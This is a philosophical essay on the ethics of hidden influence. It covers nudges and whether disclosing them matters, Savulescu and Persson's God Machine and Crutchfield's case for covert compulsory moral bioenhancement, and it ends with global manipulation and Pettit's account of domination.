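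Bovens worries more about nudges that push people away from what they want. A nudge might steer you away from a choice because research shows that most people like you regret it, even though you are confident that you won't, and you may be right. Or a nudge might benefit society at your expense. But earlier preferences can't guide us in the feeding tube case, because the people who filled in the form had none.

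Bovens also asks when someone has really come to prefer what a nudge led her to choose. He compares her to the fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. The fox's change of mind doesn't fit his other tastes, since he still likes juicy fruit, and it wouldn't last if someone lowered the vine. Likewise, a customer genuinely prefers salad if the nudge has changed her tastes so that she chooses it everywhere, but not if she eats it only when it is at the front of the counter.

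This is a sensible test of whether a preference is stable, but a thorough enough manipulator could easily pass it by changing all of someone's tastes at once. Bovens holds that people can rationally have preferences they didn't acquire autonomously. In a footnote, however, he admits to being "slightly nervous" about relying on this when the nudge went against what people originally took to be good for them, and he has reason to be. We could avoid the circle by asking people beforehand whether they accept the way the nudge would change them.

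### Announcing a policy and noticing a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal images even for good ends. Bovens explains why with the example of a government that wants to reduce obesity and slips pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. If the government announced that it was using subliminal images to improve public health, viewers would know about the general policy, but they still couldn't detect any particular image without special equipment. They would have to trust the government not to add advertisements for itself before the next election.

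Bovens distinguishes type interference transparency, which means people know about the general policy, from token interference transparency, which means they can recognise each instance of it. He requires only that a watchful person could recognise each instance. The manager need not put up a sign beside the salad, because a watchful customer can see where the salad is and work out why. Bovens thinks this protects people who voted against being nudged, since they can spot each nudge and protest if the government goes too far.

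But seeing an arrangement is easier than seeing the purpose behind it. A customer who doesn't know about the effect of eye-level shelves may look straight at the salad without suspecting anything. Vera could likewise have watched her page closely with no particular reason to suspect her son.

The publicity principle, which requires that officials be able to defend a policy openly, may not fill this gap. Hansen and Jespersen argue that satisfying such a principle doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable. The philosopher Martin Wilkinson finds the principle too imprecise, and some governments seem quite comfortable defending very manipulative policies.

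Some political theorists have proposed a disclosure test to judge how manipulative a hidden nudge is. We imagine the nudger fully and honestly explaining her reasons to the people she is nudging, then ask how embarrassed she would be and whether they would feel manipulated.

To explain where she puts the food, a cafeteria manager would have to say that people tend to take food at eye level, and that she put the healthy food there because she wants them to eat well. Most managers could say this without embarrassment, and most customers would probably not mind. A supermarket manager might have to say that he gives the eye-level shelf to whichever company pays him most. He would be less willing to say so, and his customers would have more reason to feel manipulated. On this account, both managers manipulate people as long as they keep quiet, but the cafeteria manager does so only mildly.

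The test also helps with Irving's case. He could tell Tonya without embarrassment that he wanted her to be safe, but he would find it awkward to add that he was making her partner seem more frightening than the facts warranted. That suggests the exaggeration is the most manipulative part of what he did. Vera's son would pass the test, because he could explain his reasons for ordering the stories without shame. But his willingness to explain doesn't give Vera a chance to refuse unless he actually does so.

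In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) replies to the objection that nudging gives officials a power to impose their will on citizens, which he calls alien control. He argues that citizens can avoid this if nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. This argument defends government nudging, but it wouldn't cover officials who nudged people without the public's knowledge.

### Do nudges work in the open?

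Bovens had some reason to suggest that nudges "work best in the dark". People buying a car often add an expensive radio, though they would never spend that much on the same radio the next day. When someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent. If nudges also lose their effect when someone points them out, anyone who wants their benefits has to accept some secrecy.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning* with hypothetical advance directives, forms that record which treatments people would want if they became too ill to say. Hagmann (2014), in a talk about the same project also called *Warning*, reports a sample of 216 *New York Times* readers and 543 university alumni, with an average age of about 50. The form asked about their overall goal for care and about specific treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes. According to Carnegie Mellon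 University, the researchers randomly set the form to accept or reject life-prolonging treatment by default. Half the participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and the other half learned afterwards. Everyone then filled it in again with no defaults.

The defaults influenced people's final choices about specific treatments, whether or not the researchers had warned them beforehand. They did not affect people's overall goals, because their preference for comfort was too firm.

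This is good news for people who want to nudge openly, but it also shows that warning people of an influence may do little to free them from it. The participants made their final choices on a form without any defaults, so the earlier default had apparently affected what they thought they wanted. This closely resembles the feeding-tube problem, and it arose where people had less settled views. But the participants may simply have repeated their earlier answers to save effort, since the answers had no consequences.

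Defaults also affect the choices of people who are actually ill. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Quill, McKenzie and colleagues randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients a form with comfort-oriented care already ticked, life-extending care already ticked, or nothing ticked. Most patients preferred comfort-oriented care, but the defaults influenced their choices.

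*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews many other experiments in which people had something to lose. Bruns and colleagues used a default to get participants to give away €8 of a €10 fee. Telling them about the default made no significant difference to what they gave, and it didn't make them feel more pressured or manipulated. Among the experiments on defaults with real stakes, only one, by Gråd and colleagues, found that disclosure weakened the nudge. In that experiment, the share of people who gave some of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent. In a few experiments, disclosure strengthened the nudge.

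Michaelsen also found exceptions outside that group. Disclosure made people less likely to accept luxury features in an imaginary flat, but made no difference for environmentally friendly features. It also weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. Perhaps people who know about a nudge are more likely to resist it when they don't like the option it promotes. Michaelsen suggests something like this, but calls it speculative.

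He also gives reasons for caution about the main result. In several experiments, about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about what the researchers had disclosed. In two others, about a third of the participants noticed a pre-selected option when nobody mentioned it, and even when a notice pointed it out, only almost 60 per cent did. So the experiments support the claim that telling people about a nudge rarely makes it less effective. They give weaker support to the claim that people who understand a nudge will still go along with it.

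We also can't assume that citizens would respond to a government the way participants responded to researchers. In most experiments with real stakes, the researcher did the nudging, and many participants depended on researchers' approval to get paid. Often the nudge was meant to get them to answer extra questions without pay, so a notice about it could sound like a request for a favour. In one experiment, a disclosure message by itself seemed to affect people's behaviour more than the default did.

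You can also know that someone is trying to influence you without knowing how. In a Californian study, researchers hung notices on people's doors that asked them to save energy. Some mentioned the environment, future generations or saving money, and others said that most of the neighbours were already saving energy. The notice about the neighbours reduced electricity use the most, but people rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason for saving. They knew they were being asked to save energy but didn't understand why the request worked.

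### What people think of hidden nudges

Michaelsen reports that people generally found overt measures more acceptable than covert ones in several studies, including a 2013 survey on nudges by Felsen, Castelo and Reiner. This preference may not reflect an objection to secrecy, because, as Michaelsen points out, such surveys usually compare quite different measures. One compared telling employees about the benefits of a medical plan with enrolling them automatically. Someone who preferred the information may have disliked automatic enrolment even if the employer did it openly.

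When people are nudged themselves, disclosing the nudge usually makes little difference to how autonomous or satisfied they feel. But in some experiments, people thought worse of the nudger when they learned about a default only afterwards. We can't conclude from this whether hidden influence is wrong in itself, because people might be reacting to the secrecy or wondering what else the nudger had hidden.

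### A small effect and a weak excuse

Researchers disagree about how much nudges achieve. Journals are more likely to publish successful experiments than failed ones, which can make a method look more effective than it is. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias in the research on nudging. Maier and colleagues then argued that, after correcting for it, no evidence remained that nudges work. But in trials by government nudge units in Britain and the United States, involving more than 23 million people, some nudges did work, though much less well than in published studies. Averages can also mislead, since defaults may have large effects while other nudges do almost nothing.

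A nudge that works at first may fail later. A teacher who shouts gets attention today but may have to shout louder every week. Similarly, people who rely on nudges may take less responsibility for their own welfare and so need more nudging over time. Bovens says that we would need evidence to find out whether this happens, and that it would be difficult to collect. People nudged toward salad may also acquire a taste for it and no longer need the nudge.

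This evidence weakens one excuse for hiding nudges, which is that their benefits are too great to risk losing. If the benefits are small and telling people about the nudge rarely reduces them, secrecy achieves little. The evidence doesn't show whether an effective hidden nudge would wrong anyone.

### Can a nudge be manipulative and still justified?

According to the encyclopedia entry, Wilkinson argues that some nudges are morally justified even though they are manipulative, as do Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen. This possibility matters because much of the debate assumes that a nudge is acceptable only if it isn't manipulative.

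One justification for manipulative nudges is consent. Wilkinson argues that these nudges don't reduce people's autonomy if they consent to them, just as a woman who sets her own alarm clock fast consents to being misled about the time.

A large benefit might justify a manipulative nudge. Suppose a clinic books everyone over fifty for a cancer test, and most people turn up only because they never get round to cancelling. Even if this is manipulative, the clinic may be justified because it saves lives and there is no equally good way to do so. But that wouldn't justify keeping quiet about how the booking works. The clinic could add a line to its letter explaining that it books people in because many forget to do it themselves. If as many people still came, the clinic would have no reason to leave the line out.

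What a nudge replaces also matters. A supermarket that stops selling its best shelf to the highest bidder and puts vegetables there may manipulate its customers less than it did before, even if it doesn't announce the change. That counts in favour of the new arrangement, though putting up a sign would improve it further.

If most nudges don't need secrecy, both sides in the dispute about Tonya can recommend disclosing them. People who think hidden influence is wrong in itself will say that nudgers owe disclosure to the people they nudge, and defenders of the risk view will say that disclosure brings useful feedback with little downside.

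The two sides disagree about cases where disclosure does make a difference. In the experiment by Gråd and colleagues, about 12 in 100 people seem to have given to charity only because nobody told them about the default. These donors resemble Leah's friends who would have refused her advice, except that the benefit went to someone else. A welfarist would therefore also have to ask whether the donations did more good than the money would have done if the donors had kept it.

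### With no box to tick

The employees in the pension scheme can see the deduction on their payslips every month. Anyone who would rather have the money now can tick the box to opt out. An employee who thinks the firm has chosen a bad fund can complain to the people who chose it and, if they won't listen, tell her colleagues. The scheme also serves an aim most employees already had when they joined, since few people want to be poor in old age.

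Suppose the firm instead sets out to make its employees want to save. Over several years, it edits the staff newsletter so that they come to care more about retirement and less about holidays, without telling anyone what it is doing. They might end up with the same pensions. But an employee who would have preferred the holidays can't opt out, because she doesn't know there is anything to refuse. She may never discover the plan, even if she reads every issue carefully, and until she does, she can't ask anyone to defend it. If she is pleased with her pension when she retires, her approval alone can't justify what the firm did, because the firm gave her the preference she is judging by.

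## Proposals to improve a whole population without its knowledge

The firm's newsletter changed how a few hundred employees felt about saving, but some philosophers have considered secretly changing everyone's minds. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a computer that secretly changes the minds of people about to commit terrible crimes. Parker Crutchfield argues that if everyone should be required to take a drug that makes them morally better, it would be best to give it to them secretly.

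### What the God Machine does

In Savulescu and Persson's story, set in 2050, genetically modified neurons send signals about everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions to a powerful computer, which can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If a man intends to murder someone and is certain to act on it, the computer intervenes and he "changes his mind". It does not intervene to prevent minor lies and infidelities. It rarely has to act, because drugs and other methods have already made almost everyone more altruistic and fair-minded.

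Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe the timing slightly differently: the machine acts when someone is about to decide to do something like murder, torture or rape, or immediately after he has decided, and it may make him forget the idea. They don't expect anyone to build such a machine in the foreseeable future. They want to find out whether anything could justify the horror most people feel at the thought of it.

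The machine's existence need not be secret. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review its work, which would be hard to arrange without the public knowing. But people could not tell whether the machine had ever changed their minds. In Bovens's terms, they could know about the general policy without being able to recognise any instance of it.

### Staying in a locked room

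Persson and Savulescu argue that people who would never have tried to commit a grave crime are as free with the machine as without it. They rely on Harry Frankfurt's argument about moral responsibility, not his account of wanting to have one's desires. Suppose you are reading in a room and decide to stay, not knowing that someone has locked the door. You couldn't have left, but you thought about it exactly as you would have if the door had been unlocked, so Persson and Savulescu conclude that you stayed freely.

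They add a version in which you don't know whether the door is locked. You could check, but you don't bother because you want to stay anyway. You freely chose not to check, and it would be odd if whether you stayed freely depended on what you would have found. Similarly, a woman who never thinks of killing anyone lives by her own reasons, and the machine does nothing to her. She deserves as much credit for her conduct as she would if the machine didn't exist.

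This is a good argument about freedom and credit, but it doesn't show that nobody has wronged her. If your landlord locks your bedroom door every night and unlocks it before you wake, you stay in your room freely, but you can still object to what he does. Robert Sparrow similarly argues in *Better living through chemistry* that the machine could make people unfree through domination.

The machine also reads everyone's mind, including the minds it never changes. Persson and Savulescu reply that billions of people are comfortable believing in a God who knows their every thought, and nobody complains that this God violates their privacy. They suggest that people may have no right to privacy, because if they did, an all-knowing God would violate it and so could not be perfectly good. But whether someone violates your privacy can depend on who they are. You may be happy for your doctor to examine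 you and still object if your neighbour tries. Similarly, a believer may accept that God reads her mind but object to the machine doing so, because she thinks God has an authority over her that no engineer has.

### The freedom to fall

Persson and Savulescu accept that would-be murderers lose some freedom. The law forbids murder but leaves people able to commit it, while the machine makes it impossible. They call the interference bad in itself and think that only preventing something worse can justify it. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their 2012 conclusion that any loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims".

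John Harris (2010) thinks such proposals undervalue the freedom people would lose. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he appeals to *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He thinks the ability to do right is worthless without the freedom to do wrong.

The "freedom to fall" could mean the freedom to do wrong or the freedom to choose to do wrong. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that someone who loses only his freedom of action may keep his immoral motives. A prisoner, for example, can go on planning revenge. The God Machine takes away more freedom than prison does, because it changes what a person decides.

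According to the same paper, Harris values the freedom to fall partly because he thinks autonomy and virtue depend on it. A man deserves no credit for sparing his victim if the machine changed his mind. But he also wouldn't deserve any if a passer-by had grabbed his arm, and nobody thinks the passer-by should have held back to give him a chance to be virtuous.

Harris also argues that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes, and he compares living under it to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and would keep nearly all their freedom, as they do under decent laws. They quote Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple's abuse of their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil when it requires such suffering. This answer is convincing about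 cruelty to a child, because the child suffers for whatever her parents learn.

In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris also asks whether something can be a moral enhancement if it prevents people from autonomously choosing to try to be good. That is a fair question about drugs meant to improve character. But Persson and Savulescu don't call the God Machine a moral enhancement, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right. They defend it as a way to protect victims.

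Harris also asks who would regulate the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that their elected assembly could decide borderline cases, while some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be permanently on the list of things the machine prevents. If members were about to take torture off that list, the machine would stop them. This might prevent a dreadful law, but when the assembly voted to keep the list unchanged, nobody could tell whether its members had made up their own minds.

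A would-be murderer still seems to have no complaint about being stopped. Persson and Savulescu say that a right to autonomy doesn't include a right to commit atrocities, and other people could have used force against him. He may have a better complaint about the secrecy. The machine hasn't changed his motives, so he may form the same plan next week, and he won't know that he needs help. Telling him afterwards what had happened would not make his intended victim less safe, so the need to stop the killing doesn't by itself justify hiding the intervention from him.

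### Crutchfield's premises

Moral enhancement changes people's motives. In one of Savulescu and Persson's examples, an Oxford mathematics professor passes a beggar every day and looks away. After he starts taking a drug that helps him vividly imagine her suffering, he gives her an apple. He has a good reason to do so, which he used to ignore.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that we should develop methods of moral enhancement because people can now wipe out life on Earth and it is easier to harm than to benefit. They once thought moral enhancement should be compulsory for everyone, since the most dangerous people are the least likely to volunteer. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, they moved away from that position in later work.

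In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Crutchfield (2019) starts from their earlier position. He is concerned with "ultimate harm", meaning human extinction or a world so wretched that life isn't worth living. He assumes that moral enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent such harm, and argues that if it ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. He points out that someone who finds the secrecy unacceptable can use the same argument to conclude that enhancement shouldn't be compulsory. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) drops the conditional and argues that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert.

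In Crutchfield's main example, children receive the enhancement along with their vaccinations. Nobody tells their parents or enters it in their health records, and perhaps even the doctors don't know. Crutchfield treats this as a public health measure because it protects the whole population, so he judges it by the values that guide public health policy, including utility, liberty, equality, fairness, transparency and trust.

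Alexander Zambrano, in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, questions whether moral bioenhancement should count as a public health matter. Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, thinks we can grant Crutchfield's premise that it does, because utility, liberty and equality would matter whatever we called the programme.

### Utility and equality

Crutchfield argues from utility that an open programme would miss more people than a covert one. Some would refuse on religious grounds, some would believe false rumours about side effects, and others would not turn up. Any of them might be the person who releases a plague. People who objected but had to take part would also suffer from knowing what had been done to them.

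Austin-Eames replies that we need to know how much safer secrecy would make us. According to a figure he cites, 3 per cent of people in the United Kingdom refused a Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021. Disguising the vaccine as a flu jab would have got it to them, but he thinks this would probably not have justified the damage to transparency and trust. He adds that many people might be happy to know that everyone was becoming kinder, and that a secret programme would deprive them of that happiness.

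Crutchfield thinks ultimate harm is so bad that preventing it matters far more than being honest. But secrecy might not make ultimate harm less likely. He accepts that if people discovered the programme, they might lose so much trust that society became unstable. As an invented example, suppose the risk of ultimate harm is 3 in 1,000 with an open programme. With a secret one, it is 2 in 1,000 if nobody finds out and 10 in 1,000 if the public does, because people stop accepting vaccines and believing official warnings. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the secret programme's overall risk is 3.6 in 1,000. With these figures, the open programme is safer whenever the chance of discovery is more than one in eight, however terrible ultimate harm would be.

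Crutchfield also thinks secrecy is fairer. With an open programme, rich people could pay the fines for refusing, and some doctors might decline to give the enhancement. A secret programme would treat everyone alike. He considers the objection that it would create an inequality between those who run it and those who receive it, but he says that any compulsory programme would do that. That is true, but secrecy makes the inequality worse, because only a few officials know that everyone has received the enhancement. In an open programme, a bus driver would know this as well as the minister does.

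Crutchfield concedes that an open programme would be better for transparency and possibly for trust and solidarity. But he argues that utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to moral and political philosophy, so his opponents have to show that the other values matter more. Austin-Eames rightly answers that it also matters how much of each value is at stake, since a trivial gain in something important doesn't necessarily justify a huge loss of something less important.

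According to Austin-Eames, Crutchfield's book also cites evidence that people are content for officials to make policy out of public view, provided they can look into it if they want to. But people can't ask to look into a programme they have never heard of.

### Does secrecy show more respect?

Crutchfield claims that secrecy is better than open compulsion for people's liberty and autonomy, because people can't refuse a programme they don't know about, so there is no need to penalise refusal. The penalties in an open programme could include fines, exclusion from parts of public life or even prison.

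Covert treatment may sometimes be better than open force. Arthur might prefer medicine hidden in his porridge to having two nurses hold him down while a third injects him. But suppose a state conscripts young people into the army and imprisons those who refuse to serve. It could close its military prisons by secretly adding a drug to the water that made them all want to enlist. It would no longer be punishing anyone, but it would hardly be showing them more respect, because the drug would take away the ability to refuse that even the prisoners had exercised.

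Austin-Eames similarly argues that people can decide whether avoiding the enhancement is worth the penalty if the programme is open, whereas if it is secret, someone else has already decided for them. Even people who reluctantly go along with an open programme can protest against it, vote for a party that promises to end it, or ask a doctor about side effects. Crutchfield's book argues that an intrusion on people's liberty is greater if they know about it. Austin-Eames sees no reason to accept this, because keeping people ignorant only makes them think they have more liberty than they do.

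Crutchfield divides autonomy into independence from outside manipulation and the authenticity of people's desires and values. He says secrecy makes no difference to independence, because the enhancement is the same outside influence whether or not people know about it. He doubts that the enhancement violates their independence at all, since small things influence people without their noticing. In one experiment he cites, people who found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a letter that someone seemed to have lost.

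Zambrano thinks an open programme leaves people more independent, because they can consider their new values and decide whether to accept them. Crutchfield defends his view against Zambrano in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). According to Austin-Eames, he argues that the enhancement wouldn't work if people could reject the new values. He may be right, but then the programme can succeed only if people can't judge what it has done to them, so it is hard to believe that it respects their autonomy.

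Austin-Eames is less sure that people could reject deep values just by learning where those values came from. If you found out that someone had secretly made you want to help the people you love, you would probably still want to help them. He therefore puts more weight on the chance to refuse the enhancement before it happens.

Crutchfield argues that secrecy better preserves a person's authenticity. Someone who knows a drug has changed her values will find it hard to regard them as her own, he says, while someone who doesn't know will embrace them easily. But he also says that the new capacities are "in fact not one's own". If so, secrecy gives her a false belief about whose they are and does not make her more authentic.

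Zambrano imagines an evil genius who secretly gives people immoral desires, which they accept as their own. Austin-Eames says Crutchfield accepts that those desires would be authentic, and adds that, by this standard, successful brainwashing would also produce authentic beliefs. Christman's account avoids this result because a woman who would have refused the enhancement fails his test even if she never finds out.

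### When nobody else is in danger

The God Machine protects victims, and Crutchfield's programme is meant to save humanity. Other arguments for compulsory enhancement also appeal to the safety of others. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* reports that some people favour forcing such enhancement on psychopaths, who do a great deal of harm to society.

Suppose engineers adjust the God Machine so that it improves people's careers and friendships. Priya has decided to turn down a job in Lisbon and not to call her old friend Marek after a quarrel. The machine changes both decisions. She loves the job, she and Marek are soon close again, and she thinks she changed her mind on her own. Suppose also that the machine never makes a mistake and alters her mind no more than it would alter a murderer's.

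Savulescu and Persson couldn't justify this by pointing to victims, because there aren't any. Even if a right to autonomy doesn't include a right to torture children, it surely includes a right to turn down a job. A passer-by would have been justified in using force to stop the murderer, but nobody would have been justified in forcing Priya to sign the contract. Savulescu and Persson don't defend a machine like this one, and their rule seems to forbid it. They say that interfering with people's freedom is bad unless it prevents something worse, and missing a good job is far less bad than being murdered.

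The argument about the locked room would still apply to people whose minds the new machine never changed, but there would be very few of them. Most people never plan a murder, but almost everyone has chosen the wrong job or neglected a good friend by the age of forty.

Harris's objection is also more persuasive in Priya's case. Ivan complained that a child had to suffer so that other people could know good and evil. If Priya turns down the job and regrets it, she suffers for a mistake that she herself learns from. The freedom to fall is much easier to defend when the person who falls is the only one hurt than when falling means killing someone.

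Crutchfield's public health argument doesn't apply to Priya either. He says it is permissible to quarantine a patient with a highly infectious disease, but not one with an equally serious disease that isn't infectious. Turning down a job doesn't endanger other people as an infectious disease does. Nor can he say that changing her mind without her knowledge spares her a penalty, because nobody would be entitled to penalise her for staying at home. The alternatives are to advise her or leave her alone, and neither restricts her liberty.

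Crutchfield also says that an open programme would be just as paternalistic as a secret one. That is true, but in Priya's case it is a reason to reject both. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* holds that forcing moral enhancement on people against their expressed will is inadmissible paternalism, even for their own sake. Priya hadn't objected, but only because she didn't know there was anything to object to.

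The argument from utility still applies. If Priya is better off and there are no side effects, a welfarist has no objection, because benefits to her count as much as benefits to anyone else. The welfarist can say that the original God Machine seems easier to justify only because murder is so much worse than a dull career. To test this, suppose the machine saves one life in each of two cases. In one, it stops a man from killing a stranger. In the other, a woman who fully understands her condition refuses an operation that would save her life, and the machine makes her agree to it. If the two lives saved would be equally good, and nothing else is at stake, the welfarist must say that the woman has no stronger complaint than the man. Most people would disagree, because the woman, unlike the man, was deciding about her own life.

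Marek's case is less simple, because the machine also affects him when it gets Priya to call. He was glad to hear from her because he thought she had missed him. He might feel differently if he learned that she had decided not to call and the machine had changed her mind. And since the machine works on everyone, he can't be sure that he forgave her of his own accord.

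## What changes when hidden influence covers a whole society

Suppose the machine that sent Priya to Lisbon changes one decision a year for each person in a society of 60 million, always for the better. If Priya has a small complaint, there may just be 60 million small complaints. But hidden influence on that scale may also affect the society in ways that influencing one person never does.

### Adding up small wrongs

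A bank clerk who moves a penny from each of a million accounts into his own has committed a serious theft of £10,000, but no customer has lost more than a penny. If hidden influence adds up in this way, someone who steers a whole country does a great deal of wrong, but each citizen has no greater complaint than if he had steered only her.

This way of counting may help the steerer. Many philosophers doubt that small complaints add up when different people hold them. They think, for example, that saving one man's life matters more than curing any number of mild headaches. If they are right, and each citizen's complaint is about as serious as a headache, saving one life would be enough to justify the machine steering everybody.

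But scale can also make each person's complaint more serious. People with red hair can rent elsewhere if one landlord refuses them, but they have nowhere to rent if every landlord does, even though each landlord has done only what the first one did. Similarly, Vera can compare her news page with her neighbour's newspaper and wonder why the stories come in a different order. If her son arranged every page and paper in the country, she would have no independent source to compare hers with.

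Someone who covertly steers a whole society may shape people's entire outlook, hold power over all of them, take over decisions they make together, and make the same mistake about everyone at once. A perfect steerer would avoid only some of these dangers.

### From steering a choice to making the chooser

Influence can be pervasive because it reaches many people or because it shapes much of what each of them thinks. The pension default reached everyone in the firm but affected only one choice. Global manipulation shapes all or most of a person's beliefs, desires and values. Philosophers discuss it mainly in arguments about free will and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, usually imagine extraordinary methods, such as supernatural intervention, engineering of the brain or brainwashing. Years of adjusted news, lessons and friendships might have the same effect more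 slowly.

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses two stories by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but wasn't wholehearted about it, so he set out to become wholehearted and succeeded. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth when she went to bed. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, is surprised that this fits everything she now cares about, and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for killing a man but that Sally isn't responsible for killing George.

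In a milder case of Mele's, Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an extra urge about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on whether his urges came from the messages or arose normally. Carl can still draw on his resolution to resist each urge, whereas the psychologists removed the values that would have made Sally resist her desire to kill.

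These cases are about blame, and the psychologists clearly did not benefit Sally. Suppose a kinder team of psychologists chooses Owen, a solitary and rather melancholy man who has spent twenty years writing a history of his village. Overnight, they give him the values of a cheerful club secretary. He throws away the manuscript, makes a dozen friends and is happier than he has ever been.

Irving could at least say he helped Tonya do what she had already decided to do, but the team can't say that to Owen, because the change served no plan of his. A welfarist who thinks only happiness matters can still say Owen is better off. But one who thinks people's lives go well when they get what they want must first decide whether to count the wants the team erased or the ones it put in their place. That difficulty remains even if the team predicted every detail of Owen's new life correctly.

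Philosophers explain the difference between Chuck and Sally in two main ways. On what De Marco and Cyr call bypassing views, Sally isn't responsible because her new values bypassed her capacity to assess values and choose which to keep. On manipulator-focused views, it matters that she is subject to another agent's will. The usual objection to these views is that a natural force could have changed her in the same way. This may be a good reason to prefer bypassing views when the question is blame. But the manipulator still matters to whether someone was wronged, since nobody would have wronged Owen if lightning had turned him into a cheerful club secretary.

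Changing a whole society makes the loss harder to discover. If the team changes only Owen, his sister can tell him that he isn't himself, but she won't notice anything wrong if the team changes everyone in the village, including her, on the same night.

### Approval that the steering produced

Owen is delighted with his new life and might thank the team if they told him what they had done. But he would also have thanked them for making him a ruthless salesman, so his gratitude is no better evidence than the approval of the patients with the feeding-tube form. Those patients at least kept the rest of their values and could use them to reconsider that one answer.

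Owen's approval also fails as permission, because the team gave him the attitudes that lead him to approve of them. This is similar to a builder knocking down your wall and then producing a letter of consent that he wrote himself. Owen may sincerely forgive the team, but that would not show they had done him no wrong, since people forgive those who have wronged them.

A manipulated person's new opinions may still be correct. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, illustrates this with *Othello*, in which Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. If she really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. If he had got the same belief from a bad dream, nobody would have manipulated him. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right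 way.

He supports this with David Enoch's work on deep oppression, which can lead people to adapt their preferences to what their oppressors allow. If a country had kept women out of its universities for generations, most women there might say they never wanted to go. Their contentment wouldn't excuse the exclusion, because the exclusion would help explain why they were content.

This reasoning counts against the steerer only if we already know that the steering was unjust. We know that keeping women out of universities is unjust, whatever they come to prefer, but we are still trying to determine whether it is unjust to make Owen happier in secret. So a steerer can't defend himself by pointing to approval he produced, but producing it doesn't prove him guilty either.

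Tonya's later approval is better evidence, because she wanted to leave her partner before Irving frightened her. Priya might likewise judge her job in Lisbon by what she had always wanted from work. But if a machine has been adjusting what people want from work since they left school, they have no independent standard to judge by.

### Does upbringing face the same objection?

Parents also shape most of what their children come to value. A woman whose parents raised her to be kind will probably be glad they did, partly because she is kind. If approval can't justify the influence that produced it, then her approval can't justify the way her parents raised her.

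Her parents don't need it to. A small child has to get some values from somebody, and she has no settled outlook for her parents to override. Adults do have one; Owen had his book and his habits, and the team could have left him alone.

Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, gives another reason to treat upbringing differently. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he contrasts education with altering people's brains. If a teacher tells a pupil not to bully and the pupil asks why, the teacher must be ready to give reasons the pupil ought to accept, and the pupil may change the teacher's mind with a good argument. Someone who gives the pupil a drug need only ask whether it works. Sparrow thinks this difference affects the pupil's freedom even if the lesson and the drug change the brain in exactly the same way.

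Infants can't ask why, and much of upbringing is training. Parents praise a two-year-old for sharing long before he understands fairness. Sparrow accepts that Habermas may have neglected this, but holds that educators must still be able to justify what they do. Most parents who train a toddler to share will explain why when he is six, and by sixteen he may have persuaded them that some of their rules are unreasonable.

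Children usually have influences besides their parents. A girl with strict parents may have an easygoing grandmother, a school friend from a different sort of family and a library card. If her parents belong to a sect that keeps her away from all of these and punishes questions, her upbringing is much closer to what the team did to Owen, and her later approval of it deserves as little weight as his. Someone who secretly adjusted everything a society read and heard would put adults in a similar position, except that the sect's children can at least see who is in charge.

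Rival influences matter partly because they help people discover mistakes, and someone who steered a society without ever making mistakes would not need them for that purpose. The risk of mistakes does less to explain why it matters that people can ask for reasons. A sixteen-year-old, for example, may resent an unexplained order even when she suspects it is sensible.

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is good-natured and never interferes. The master may let him marry, choose his own work and go where he likes, but everything the slave does still depends on the master's continued good mood. Pettit compares such a person to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack, which can go where it likes only as long as the rider allows it.

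Pettit calls this condition domination. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it as he sees fit and nothing forces him to respect other people's interests as they judge them. A tax office also interferes with people's choices, but it doesn't dominate them if they can challenge its demands in court and vote out the government that set the tax.

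Savulescu and Persson argued that people who never intend a serious crime are as free with the God Machine as without it. Sparrow answers that the machine could use its crime-prevention techniques to control people's motives more generally, so everyone is in the slave's position, including those whose minds it never alters.

Sparrow concludes that the machine removes people's freedom altogether, which is a stronger conclusion than Pettit's definition supports. Pettit defines people as dominated "to the extent that" certain conditions hold, so they can be more or less dominated. A machine built so that it could only respond to plans for murder would dominate people far less than one that could change any decision they made.

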